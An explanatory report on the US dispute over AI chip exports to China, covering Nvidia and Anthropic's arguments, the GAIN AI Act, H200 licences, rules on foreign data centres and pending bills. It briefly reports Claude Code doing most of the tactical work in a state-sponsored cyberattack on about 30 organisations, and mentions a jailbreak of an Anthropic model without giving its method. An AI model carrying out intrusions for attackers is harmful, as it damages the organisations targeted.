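This outcome raised doubts about both companies' arguments. Nvidia had argued that the United States should keep Chinese developers on American technology by selling it to them, but the Chinese government was evidently unwilling to let them stay dependent. Anthropic had described chips as China's bottleneck, but a government desperate for computing power would be unlikely to refuse a legal supply. Still, Beijing may have accepted a shortage for a few years to give Huawei customers, and the earlier orders suggest that Chinese AI companies would have bought the chips if the government had let them.

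### Huang and Amodei

The personal dispute between the two chief executives began on 11 June at a press briefing at the VivaTech conference in Paris, when Huang responded to Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Huang said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says. According to Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario*, he attributed three beliefs to Amodei: that AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it, so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that everyone will lose their jobs. Huang thought developers should work on safety in the open, saying, "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe."

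Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe and powerful AI. It pointed out that he had called for a national transparency standard that would also apply to Anthropic.

Amodei responded on the *Big Technology* podcast on 30 July, calling the idea that he wanted to control the industry "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). He was also angry at being called a "doomer" who wanted to slow things down. His father had died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 to about 95 per cent within the next few years, and Amodei said this had taught him how urgent scientific progress is. He called the argument that nobody can build AI safely "nonsense".

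Amodei was right to reject the literal accusation. Huang quoted no statement by Amodei that only Anthropic should build AI, and Amodei argued for export controls so that the United States and its allies would have powerful AI before China, not so that one company would. A weaker claim, that the policies Amodei supports would leave fewer companies able to compete, would have been harder to dismiss.

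Responding to the podcast, Nvidia's spokesperson accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source". In May the company had only hinted at regulatory capture. The accusation concerned AI regulation in general, not chips. In the interview, Amodei had called open source a "red herring", arguing that nobody can read a language model's parameters as a programmer reads ordinary source code. Nvidia, too, has a commercial interest in the matter, because everyone who downloads an open-weight model needs chips to run it.

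Anthropic said it stood by its support for "strong and balanced export controls". Neither chief executive's remarks included new evidence on smuggling, Huawei or the effect of the controls.

### What the other companies wanted

Microsoft had opposed the Diffusion Rule since February. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote that the rule would give China "a strategic advantage" in spreading its AI technology, as it had spread its 5G mobile networks a decade earlier. *Microsoft urges Trump to loosen AI chip restrictions for UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Combs, 2025) quoted Smith's complaint that the rule restricted exports to "strategically vital markets". Middle East AI News' *Microsoft chief urges Trump to scrap two-tier AI export policy* reported that he objected particularly to "Tier Two" status for countries such as Switzerland, Poland, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. The administration later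 used the same argument when it dropped the rule.

Microsoft had business reasons for its view. It sells cloud computing around the world and planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year. Under the rule, even a trusted American company could have placed no more than 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one Tier 2 country. In July, Smith warned against new export controls and asked the administration to follow its deal with the Emirates with similar deals elsewhere, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (2025). By November, Microsoft had a licence to send Nvidia chips to the Emirates. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) reported that the company expected other American firms to receive licences too.

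Oracle, another cloud provider, favoured exports even more strongly. Carnegie attributed to Oracle the phrase "flood the zone" for a policy of letting American companies sell abroad with few restrictions. Oracle's planned investment in Malaysia gave it a commercial reason to want this. AMD was in much the same position as Nvidia. It sold a reduced-performance chip to China, lost that business in April and agreed to the 15 per cent payment to get it back.

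These positions all concern exports in general, so they do not show what an American cloud company would choose if a chip could go either to its own data centre or to a Chinese competitor's. A bill in Congress soon raised that question.

### The GAIN AI Act

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Its main sponsors, Republican senator Jim Banks and Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren, attached it to the annual defence bill, which the Senate approved on 9 October by 77 votes to 20, according to MeriTalk. In November, Banks, Warren and four other senators also introduced it as a separate bill.

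Under the separate version, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a company that wanted to sell advanced data-centre chips to a buyer from China or another country under an arms embargo would have to do four things before it could get a licence:

1. Announce publicly that the chips are for sale, and give American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for them.
2. Give preference to any American buyer who wants some or all of the chips and takes real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days.
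3. Certify that it has no backlog of American orders for the same chip, or for a comparable one that uses a similar production process or supply, and that it foresees none in the next 12 months.
4. Certify that it is not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms.

The bill would have required BIS to refuse any application without these certifications. BIS could still have refused an application that had them, so the bill would have added to the existing controls without replacing them. According to Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips*, the version in the defence bill also required that foreign buyers not use the chips to compete with American companies outside the buyers' home market.

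The bill also dealt with a weakness in the 2023 rules, which had limited processing power but not memory. A chip would be covered if it met any one of several tests, and the H20 meets the memory test easily:

| Test in the bill | Threshold | H20 | Meets the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing power | TPP of 4,800 | 2,368 | No |
| Processing power and density | TPP of 2,400 and density of 1.6 | 2,368 and 2.9 | No, by 32 points of TPP |
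| Processing power and higher density | TPP of 1,600 and density of 3.2 | 2,368 and 2.9 | No |
| Memory speed | 1,400 GB/s | About 4,000 GB/s | Yes |

The right to buy first would have made little difference to the H20, because American companies could buy better chips and few would have wanted it. The backlog condition could have mattered much more. If the H20 and the Blackwell chips counted as sharing production or supply, one American customer with an overdue Blackwell order could have stopped a sale of H20s to China. But the bill defined a backlog as orders that a company could not fill within "commercially standard" times, so much would have depended on how BIS interpreted that phrase. If a year's wait was normal in the industry, an order that had been waiting for eleven months would not have counted.

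In November the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic supported the bill. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*, and Amazon declined to comment. Microsoft's support is better established, because Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) also listed it as a supporter. Google and Meta had not commented when The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* appeared. Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* called the episode a rare public split between Nvidia and two of its largest customers.

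Microsoft could oppose the Diffusion Rule yet support this bill because another part of it would let American companies with "trusted" status send chips to their own data centres in countries such as the United Arab Emirates without a licence. They would have to meet security standards, keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and undergo annual checks. The Diffusion Rule had also required trusted companies to keep half at home, but the bill had no equivalent of its 7 per cent cap per country. According to investingLive (2025), the bill's supporters liked the licence exemption because it would ease their global operations.

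Microsoft and Amazon would therefore have gained both first claim on scarce chips and fewer restrictions on where to put them. Anthropic would also have benefited from more chips in American data centres, but the bill fitted its position since January, when Amodei first asked for tighter limits on chips for China. The bill was still weaker than Anthropic wanted, because it would have allowed sales to China to continue whenever American demand was met and did not cover Chinese companies that rented chips abroad. A trusted company could have rented out its chips in Malaysia to a Chinese developer and still kept them under its own "ownership and control".

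Warren said in *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage* that the bill would ensure that American customers, including start-ups, "aren't forced to wait in line behind China's tech giants". Her argument had little to do with powerful AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, had urged Congress to keep the measure in the defence bill. Its *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025) disputed the idea that selling chips to China does not harm American buyers.

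Nvidia argued that the bill was unnecessary because the company would never deprive American customers to supply someone else. It also claimed that the bill would restrict competition worldwide and limit the computing power available to other countries. These arguments are hard to reconcile. If no American customer was waiting, Nvidia could have made the certifications truthfully, and the bill would mainly have delayed its sales by a few weeks. The bill could have blocked many sales only if there was a shortage.

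Nvidia had one good reason to worry even without a shortage. It would have had to predict a year of demand in a fast-growing market, with penalties for misrepresentation. Tom's Hardware called Nvidia's denial of a shortage "technically true" because Chinese buyers could get only reduced chips. That doesn't rule out a shortage, because a reduced chip can still take up factory capacity that would otherwise go to a better one. Anthropic had written in April that American developers could not get all the chips they wanted.

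The White House sided with Nvidia. In September Sacks urged Republican senators to drop the bill, and the law firm Akin reported in *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) that the administration feared the bill would conflict with recent deals on chip sales to China. Sacks and other officials also told Banks that the bill would achieve little, since the Commerce Department already controlled chip exports. The department did have that legal authority, but it had just used it to allow exports of the H20, and the bill's supporters wanted to limit its freedom to do so again.

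Think tanks made a more disinterested case against the bill. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the bill would restrict even older chips that posed no threat to national security, such as those designed to comply with earlier controls. Anthropic disagreed about those chips, and had argued in March that the H20, one of them, was well suited to reinforcement learning. Brookings thought the government would do more for the American lead by expanding clean energy and attracting engineers. That argument was more about priorities than about whether the bill would work, since Congress could have done both and passed the bill as well.

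The House version of the defence bill had no such provision, and in early December negotiators left it out of the final text. Huang was in Washington on 3 December to meet members of Congress and the president. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* described the outcome as a major win for Nvidia and a loss for Microsoft and Amazon. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. If Banks was right, the $5 million was ten times what Nvidia spent on all its Washington lobbying in 2023. Huang, who had just told the hearing that the best chips should go to American companies, said he did not know the details of the bill.

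### Chhabra's testimony

On 2 December, while the bill was failing, Anthropic presented its own requests to a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security, submitted a written statement, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). He called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor the United States could control. He thought the Biden administration had not acted quickly or decisively enough.

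Chhabra did not describe China as weak. He wrote that it had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and that it had more science graduates and an industrial base for manufacturing and defence more than twice the size. By his account, it lagged significantly only in chips. The best American designs were about four times as capable as China's best, and companies produced them in quantities perhaps a hundred times greater. Together, those figures would mean

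$$4 \times 100 = 400$$

times as much new computing power from American designs as from Chinese ones. Chhabra cited congressional testimony by Kessler and Lutnick for these estimates and gave no production numbers, so the result is only a rough guide. But even if the true figure was 50, a large sale of American chips could have added more to China's computing power than its own factories did.

His first request was that the government block sales to China of chips in the H200's class, whoever made them. He praised the administration for ruling out Blackwell chips and described the H200 as close to them in performance. That was an exaggeration, because a Blackwell B200 has about 2.3 times the processing power of an H200. But the H200 has nearly seven times the processing power of an H20, and faster memory, so allowing it would have been a much larger concession than the one in July. Later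 the same month, President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales.

Chhabra also rejected Lutnick's addiction theory. He argued that China's leaders would accept other countries depending on China but not the reverse, and that they would buy American chips only until they could replace them. The halt to H20 orders that summer supports his claim about dependence. It is less clear that it supports his claim about temporary purchases, since a government with that plan would have let its companies buy the chips.

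Chhabra compared AI with 5G, as Smith had done in February, but drew the opposite lesson. Smith worried that American restrictions would leave foreign markets to Chinese suppliers. Chhabra thought that American and allied companies had strengthened their future competitors by filling the gaps in China's technology. Both can be right, because Smith was writing about customers in third countries and Chhabra about sales to China, and a government could refuse to sell chips to China while selling freely to India. Anthropic had supported the Diffusion Rule, which also limited sales to third countries, but in December Chhabra endorsed the administration's plan to spread American AI around the world, as long as it did not fill Chinese-owned data centres with American chips.

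Chhabra's second request concerned the machines that make chips. Chinese factories were struggling to produce advanced chips in quantity without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and come only from the Dutch company ASML. China could not legally buy these machines, but it could still buy other tools, parts and maintenance from American allies. Chhabra wanted allied governments to match American restrictions, and more of those restrictions to cover all of China instead of particular factories. He also asked that American chip factories stop using Chinese tools.

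Restricting chipmaking machines is a better answer to Nvidia's warning about Huawei than anything Anthropic had offered in April. If Huawei grows because its customers cannot buy American chips, restrictions on chips alone might eventually defeat their purpose. Restrictions on machines limit how many chips Huawei can have made. They also last longer, since a smuggler can replace a shipment of chips more easily than a factory full of equipment. But they depend on the Netherlands, Japan and other countries, whose companies would lose sales.

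The third request was to end remote access. Chhabra wrote that Chinese companies could get round the controls by renting computing power from cloud providers, using American models over the internet and setting up subsidiaries in third countries. His only specific proposal on remote access was that Congress and the administration consider restricting access to frontier models for companies headquartered in China, a step Anthropic had already taken with its own customers in September. He did not say how the government should stop Chinese companies from renting chips, though he had identified this as a way to train models and Anthropic had raised it in April.

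To show that the danger was real, he described a cyberattack Anthropic had detected in September. The company believed with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and the human operators stepped in only for the main decisions.

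The attack is good evidence that AI can make a state's hackers more productive. It is weaker evidence for chip controls, because the attackers used an American model running on an American company's computing power and needed no advanced chips of their own. A legal ban on Chinese customers might not have stopped them either, since Anthropic already barred people in China from using Claude.

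## The dispute in 2026

### The H200 decision

Anthropic asked Congress in early December 2025 to keep the H200 out of China, and later that month President Trump approved its sale there. The decision surprised Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had been preparing stricter controls for months and thought the president agreed with them, according to officials quoted in Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks*. Then Huang telephoned Trump to recommend the sales, and the White House sent word to drop the plans. Commerce Secretary Lutnick sided with Huang, still believing it was better to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips.

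In exchange, the government required 25 per cent of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. The government had wanted 15 per cent for the H20.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department turned the decision into a formal rule. It had until then presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips. Now it would consider applications case by case for any chip with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 GB/s. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,830 and memory of 4,800 GB/s, is within both limits, and Blackwell's B200 is over both. The main conditions were:

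- The seller had to certify that American buyers could get enough of the chip and that the exports would not take factory capacity away from them.
- Exports of a chip to China could not exceed half the volume sold to customers in the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first.
- The Chinese buyer had to show that it had adequate security procedures.

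The certification about American buyers resembles the one in the GAIN AI Act, which the White House and Nvidia had helped to defeat a few weeks earlier, but the department can change its own conditions at any time without needing Congress to amend a law. The testing requirement also brought the chips from Taiwan through the United States, where the government could collect its 25 per cent as an import tariff. This avoided the constitutional ban on export taxes, which had made the H20 payment legally doubtful.

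Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) describes a House committee's summary of testimony by Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel. According to the summary, the department sent Nvidia its proposed licence conditions, Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others for comments, and Teter then explained the Chinese companies' position to American officials on a call. Nobody has established whether the department accepted any of the companies' changes. A spokesperson said that discussing conditions with licence applicants was normal and that the final conditions protected national security.

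*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the department had licensed nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. No known smuggling network has moved close to 880,000 chips. If all the licensed chips had been H200s, their combined processing power would have been nearly 18 times what the Diffusion Rule's basic allowance gave a Tier 2 country for three years.

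But none of the approved chips had shipped by May. In September, NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported that Beijing had avoided the H200 to develop its own industry. Nvidia said in August that its revenue from Chinese data centres was close to zero, and in November that it had stopped selling the H200 to China. Some of the chips did reach the country. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the army had bought H200s in October, though it was on an American export blacklist.

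At a Senate hearing in December, Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia of selling "nearly a million advanced chips to China" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If she meant these licences, she mistook approvals for sales.

### Amodei at Davos

On 20 January Amodei criticised the H200 decision in an interview with Bloomberg's editor-in-chief at the World Economic Forum in Davos. "I think this is crazy," he said. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) also quoted him as saying the sales had "incredible national security implications".

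The comparison to nuclear weapons is apt in that the seller can't get the goods back if relations worsen, but it is poor in most other respects. A single nuclear weapon is dangerous and has no peaceful use, whereas training a leading model takes thousands of H200s, and most buyers would use the chips for ordinary business. China also had capable AI companies and some advanced chips already.

In June, Amodei chose a milder comparison for current models. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* said the best analogy was with cars, airplanes or drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly made. He thought the most powerful systems might, perhaps soon, look more like weaponisable nuclear material. He also wrote that AI would change geopolitics as nuclear weapons had, and possibly more. These statements are compatible with his comparison at Davos if he was worried there about what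 China could do with the chips in a few years. But that worry depends on his forecast, and the comparison with North Korea made the danger sound immediate.

Nvidia continued to answer such criticism by arguing that a ban helps Huawei. In December 2026, Huang told members of the House that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. The Business Times called this the strongest argument against the supporters of tighter controls. China's response to the H200 weakens it. Beijing discouraged sales of the chip even though Washington allowed them, so Huawei would have had much of that protection even without a ban.

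### Two scenarios for 2028

On 14 May Anthropic published *2028*, a paper on competition with China that argued for tighter controls by describing two versions of the year 2028. Anthropic expected AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a data center" to exist by then.

In the first scenario, the United States has restricted China's access to chips and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. When an American company releases a model that is a large step forward, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to strengthen their computer security and agree on rules for AI, and American AI becomes the basis of the world economy. Washington can also bargain with Beijing about safety from a stronger position.

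In the second scenario, the United States has left the gaps open or relaxed the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI in its economy and armed forces faster than the United States does, and its hackers get into critical infrastructure around the world. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres to poorer countries.

Anthropic reversed Nvidia's argument about Huawei, saying that if Chinese customers can buy, smuggle or rent American chips, Huawei no longer has to supply them and can export its own. Huawei would also lose customers at home, and that loss would outweigh the gain in exports if it could easily expand production. But Anthropic believes Huawei's factories are the bottleneck, in which case every American chip in China frees a Chinese one for export.

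The second scenario looks much like the present. Anthropic estimated in the same paper that American models were at least several months ahead, so a gap of a few months in 2028 would mean little had changed. It was therefore arguing that the existing controls were not enough, though it also called them "incredibly successful".

Two scenarios are also too few. In both, the size of the American lead depends on how strict the controls are. China might instead stay close despite strict controls, because its own chips improve or its engineers find better methods. It might also fall behind despite loose controls, because its government keeps refusing American chips. Elsewhere, the paper discusses Chinese chipmaking and innovation and considers neither sufficient, but the scenarios don't indicate how likely each outcome is.

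Anthropic had also moved slightly towards Huang's view of the competition. In April 2025 it had written that the first country to build powerful AI would gain a decisive advantage. Now it wrote that "race" was a misleading word because the two countries were in a continuing contest with no finish line. Huang had called AI an "infinite race". Anthropic still disagreed with Huang about urgency, since it thought that 2026 might be the United States' best chance to break away.

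Anthropic made three requests in the paper. It wanted the government to spend more on enforcement and close the gaps that let China smuggle chips, use foreign data centres and buy chipmaking machines. It also wanted measures against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, including a law making clear that unauthorised distillation is illegal. Finally, it wanted the administration to keep promoting exports of American AI. None of these requests mentioned the H200, the subject of Anthropic's first request to the Senate in December, although looser chip controls were among the causes of the second scenario.

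In his June essay, Amodei proposed that democracies form a coalition whose members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely and deny them to adversaries. He criticised treating AI as trade policy, with the aim of spreading American technology around the world. Anthropic had praised the administration a month earlier for pursuing that aim. The two positions are consistent only if the exports go mainly to countries willing to keep the technology from China. Amodei also endorsed two bills in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH.

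### Export controls on Anthropic's own models

In June, three days after Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls against the company. BIS sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a published rule. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* reported that the apparent cause was a concern that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised with the administration about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

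The letter is private, but Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told ChinaTalk that it restricted access to the model from other countries and by foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic took Fable offline for everyone the same day, probably because it could not quickly check every user's nationality.

In December 2025 Anthropic had asked the government to consider restricting access to frontier models for companies headquartered in China. The letter went much further and applied to foreigners in general, including those in allied countries. McGuire also pointed out that the administration was not enforcing Biden-era controls on model exports, yet had now introduced its own.

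By 26 July, The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026) was calling the restrictions "brief curbs" on foreign access to Fable and Mythos, another Anthropic model. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, said they were meant to keep infrastructure safe.

### Pacing and China

By September, Amodei wanted American companies to slow down as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI was improving too fast for safety work to keep up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each leading AI company, having democracies agree on limits to the speed of progress, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China's.

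The essay's requests about China were mostly familiar. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked the United States not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking machines, and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. NDTV adds that he wanted to stop companies in authoritarian countries from distilling American models without permission, and to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". His proposed slowdown in the United States gave these requests a new purpose, because an American company that slows down gives up some of its lead.

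The Chinese government objected to the combination. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) also quoted an editorial in the state-run Global Times that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" with a superficial concern for safety. Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, said that if Washington hoped for cooperation on AI, China wanted it to lift measures such as export controls, because talks on sensitive subjects need trust.

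President Trump attacked the essay from the opposite position, calling efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. He and Amodei nevertheless agreed that China should not catch up. Trump held back because China controlled the supply of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and many other products. Under a 2025 truce between the two governments, China kept supplying them in return for lower tariffs. NDTV reported that the administration had so far refrained from harsher measures against smuggling in Southeast Asia, and Kyle Chan of Brookings thought that it had to "tread carefully" because China could retaliate. Anthropic's papers discussed at length the value of denying China chips but included little about the risk of retaliation.

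On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) summed up his position on China as pursuing coordination on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. His five proposed principles for legislation concerned how developers should assess, test and pace their own models. By then the administration had acted on one of his older requests about China.

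### The November rule on foreign data centres

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese companies abroad. Anthropic had asked for this in April 2025 and several times since. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the rule has two main parts.

The first applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an arms embargo. In H100s, that is

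$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}830} \approx 758$$

The limit applies to the combined total across linked sites that work as one, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing its chips among several buildings. The department also applied the limit to customers from other countries that are training models for Chinese companies.

The second part requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, except for certain buyers with American ties. It also requires a licence for those going to the United Arab Emirates, except for approved companies. The Diffusion Rule had put all six countries in Tier 2. The new rule formally abolished the Diffusion Rule, which the administration had stopped enforcing 18 months earlier, but restored a licence requirement for some of the countries that mattered most to Anthropic's argument about smuggling.

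The threshold is much lower than the 50,000 chips at which Anthropic had wanted high-risk countries to sign agreements. A cluster of 758 H800s could still have trained V3 in about five months, based on the 2.788 million chip hours that DeepSeek reported. Developers now use far more computing power for their leading models, which would take years to train on such a cluster. A Chinese company could also rent a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected data centres. The rule restricts training more than use, because these chips could answer users' questions well enough but would be of little use for one large training run, in which chips have to exchange data constantly.

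It also depends on sellers finding out who a data centre's customers are, a burden the department placed on them. If a foreign data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, the law presumes the seller knew of any Chinese use. That gives sellers a stronger incentive to check than the written promises that smugglers had easily given to Dell and Supermicro. But a Chinese developer can still hide behind a shell company, and Chan had warned in September that enforcement would mean monitoring data centres in several countries.

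The department exempted computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products, videos or other content to users. This spares much of the ordinary business of companies such as ByteDance. It also requires checking how the chips are used, because the same chips can train a language model.

China used enough chips remotely for the rule to matter. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), a German article for investors, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that about 23 per cent of China's AI computing power is abroad. Nvidia had warned in July that the proposal could materially affect its business, so the department was working on it well before the Nvidia scandal that autumn.

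### Huang's resignation and return

On 29 October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive. She is a former executive of Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer under investigation over suspected smuggling. China has denied the allegation about her, and The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators* says that Reuters could not reach her for comment.

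Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with her on 8 November. He has said that he never believed she was a spy and does not think he gave her sensitive information. He resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump and Vice President JD Vance had pressed directors to do so, according to Lau and colleagues.

The affair led Congress to examine how the administration had handled Nvidia. The New York Times reported that Commerce Department agents had investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the records of the H200 licences on 19 November. On the day of Huang's return, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian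 companies on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell them American technology.

Huang answered questions from House members behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December and appeared before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the senators (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He had maintained since May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion to China, a position he gave up with this statement.

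Huang maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. The senators focused on a November 2025 interview in which he had said the company had found "no diversion". Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Teter had put Megaspeed on Nvidia's list of barred customers in June 2025. Huang testified that he learned of this only later and could not recall when. He said Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Warren accused him of lying to the public and to investors, and he replied that his statements had been truthful.

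Whether Huang knew that his general counsel had cut off one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia is a question for investigators. But even by his own account, he did not know this when he denied diversion, so Nvidia's public assurances were unreliable. In his opening statement, Huang said that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Mast called this kind of ignorance "willful blindness".

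### Nvidia accepts tracking

Nvidia had begun to change its policy before the hearings. On 30 November it announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where its processors are so that the US government can audit them. Nvidia and other companies had earlier argued, through an industry group, that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. The Standard also reported that Nvidia was open to supporting government limits on exports of advanced chips to American adversaries, and called this a notable shift.

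Location tracking would have made the alleged Supermicro scheme, with its warehouses of dummy servers, much harder. A real server moved to China would either report the wrong country or stop reporting, and either should prompt questions.

But the requirement applies only to some cloud companies, and a smuggler can pose as another kind of buyer. It also relies on Nvidia to enforce a rule against its own customers. Nvidia announced the requirement the day before the House questioned Huang, so it had an obvious reason to look cooperative. The policy was also voluntary, so a later management could reverse it, and Congress was considering a legally binding version.

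### The four bills

Four bills in Congress would go further than the November rule and Nvidia's announcement.

| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad | Congressional leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad | Congressional leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill |
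| MATCH Act | Press allies to stop selling China advanced chipmaking equipment | Congressional leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department regulate the renting of chips abroad | Passed the House as a separate bill |

The AI OVERWATCH Act has changed considerably since the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the original version in January by 42 votes to 2. That version would have required the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and would have let Congress block a licence with a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). That power would have been hard to use because the president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

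The later version bans the best chips outright. Lau and colleagues described the ban as permanent, but Eastland, writing after congressional leaders had approved the measure, reported that it would last at least 18 months. If it took effect in January 2027, an 18-month ban would last until the middle of 2028 and cover the years that Anthropic considers most important, but that is short compared with the infinite race Huang describes.

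The ban on Blackwell-class chips would not by itself stop the H200 sales that Amodei condemned at Davos. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so this part of the bill would mainly prevent him or a successor from allowing their sale there later. The provisions on remote access could have more effect.

The Chip Security Act would make tracking compulsory and require chipmakers to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached a barred user. Unlike Nvidia's own requirement, the act would apply to all makers of advanced chips, regardless of the first buyer.

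The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips and is the closest of the four to what Chhabra requested in December 2025. American officials would first negotiate with allies, mainly the Netherlands and Japan, to restrict what companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron can sell to China. If that failed, the administration would apply American controls to those companies directly. An earlier draft would have banned them from servicing certain machines already in China, but negotiators changed the ban to a requirement for American permission. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China. European leaders have urged Washington not to go ahead.

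The Remote Access Security Act would fill a gap in the law by letting the department require a licence for remote access itself, if it decided that the use could seriously harm national security or foreign policy. The November rule instead controls the shipment of chips and how data centres use them. The act is not one of the three bills that leaders agreed to attach to the defence bill, though OVERWATCH partly overlaps with it.

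The defence bill appeals to the sponsors because Congress has passed one every year for decades. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House version contained no comparable chip restrictions, so supporters of the restrictions had to get them into the final bill while negotiators combined the two texts. The GAIN AI Act had failed at that stage a year earlier.

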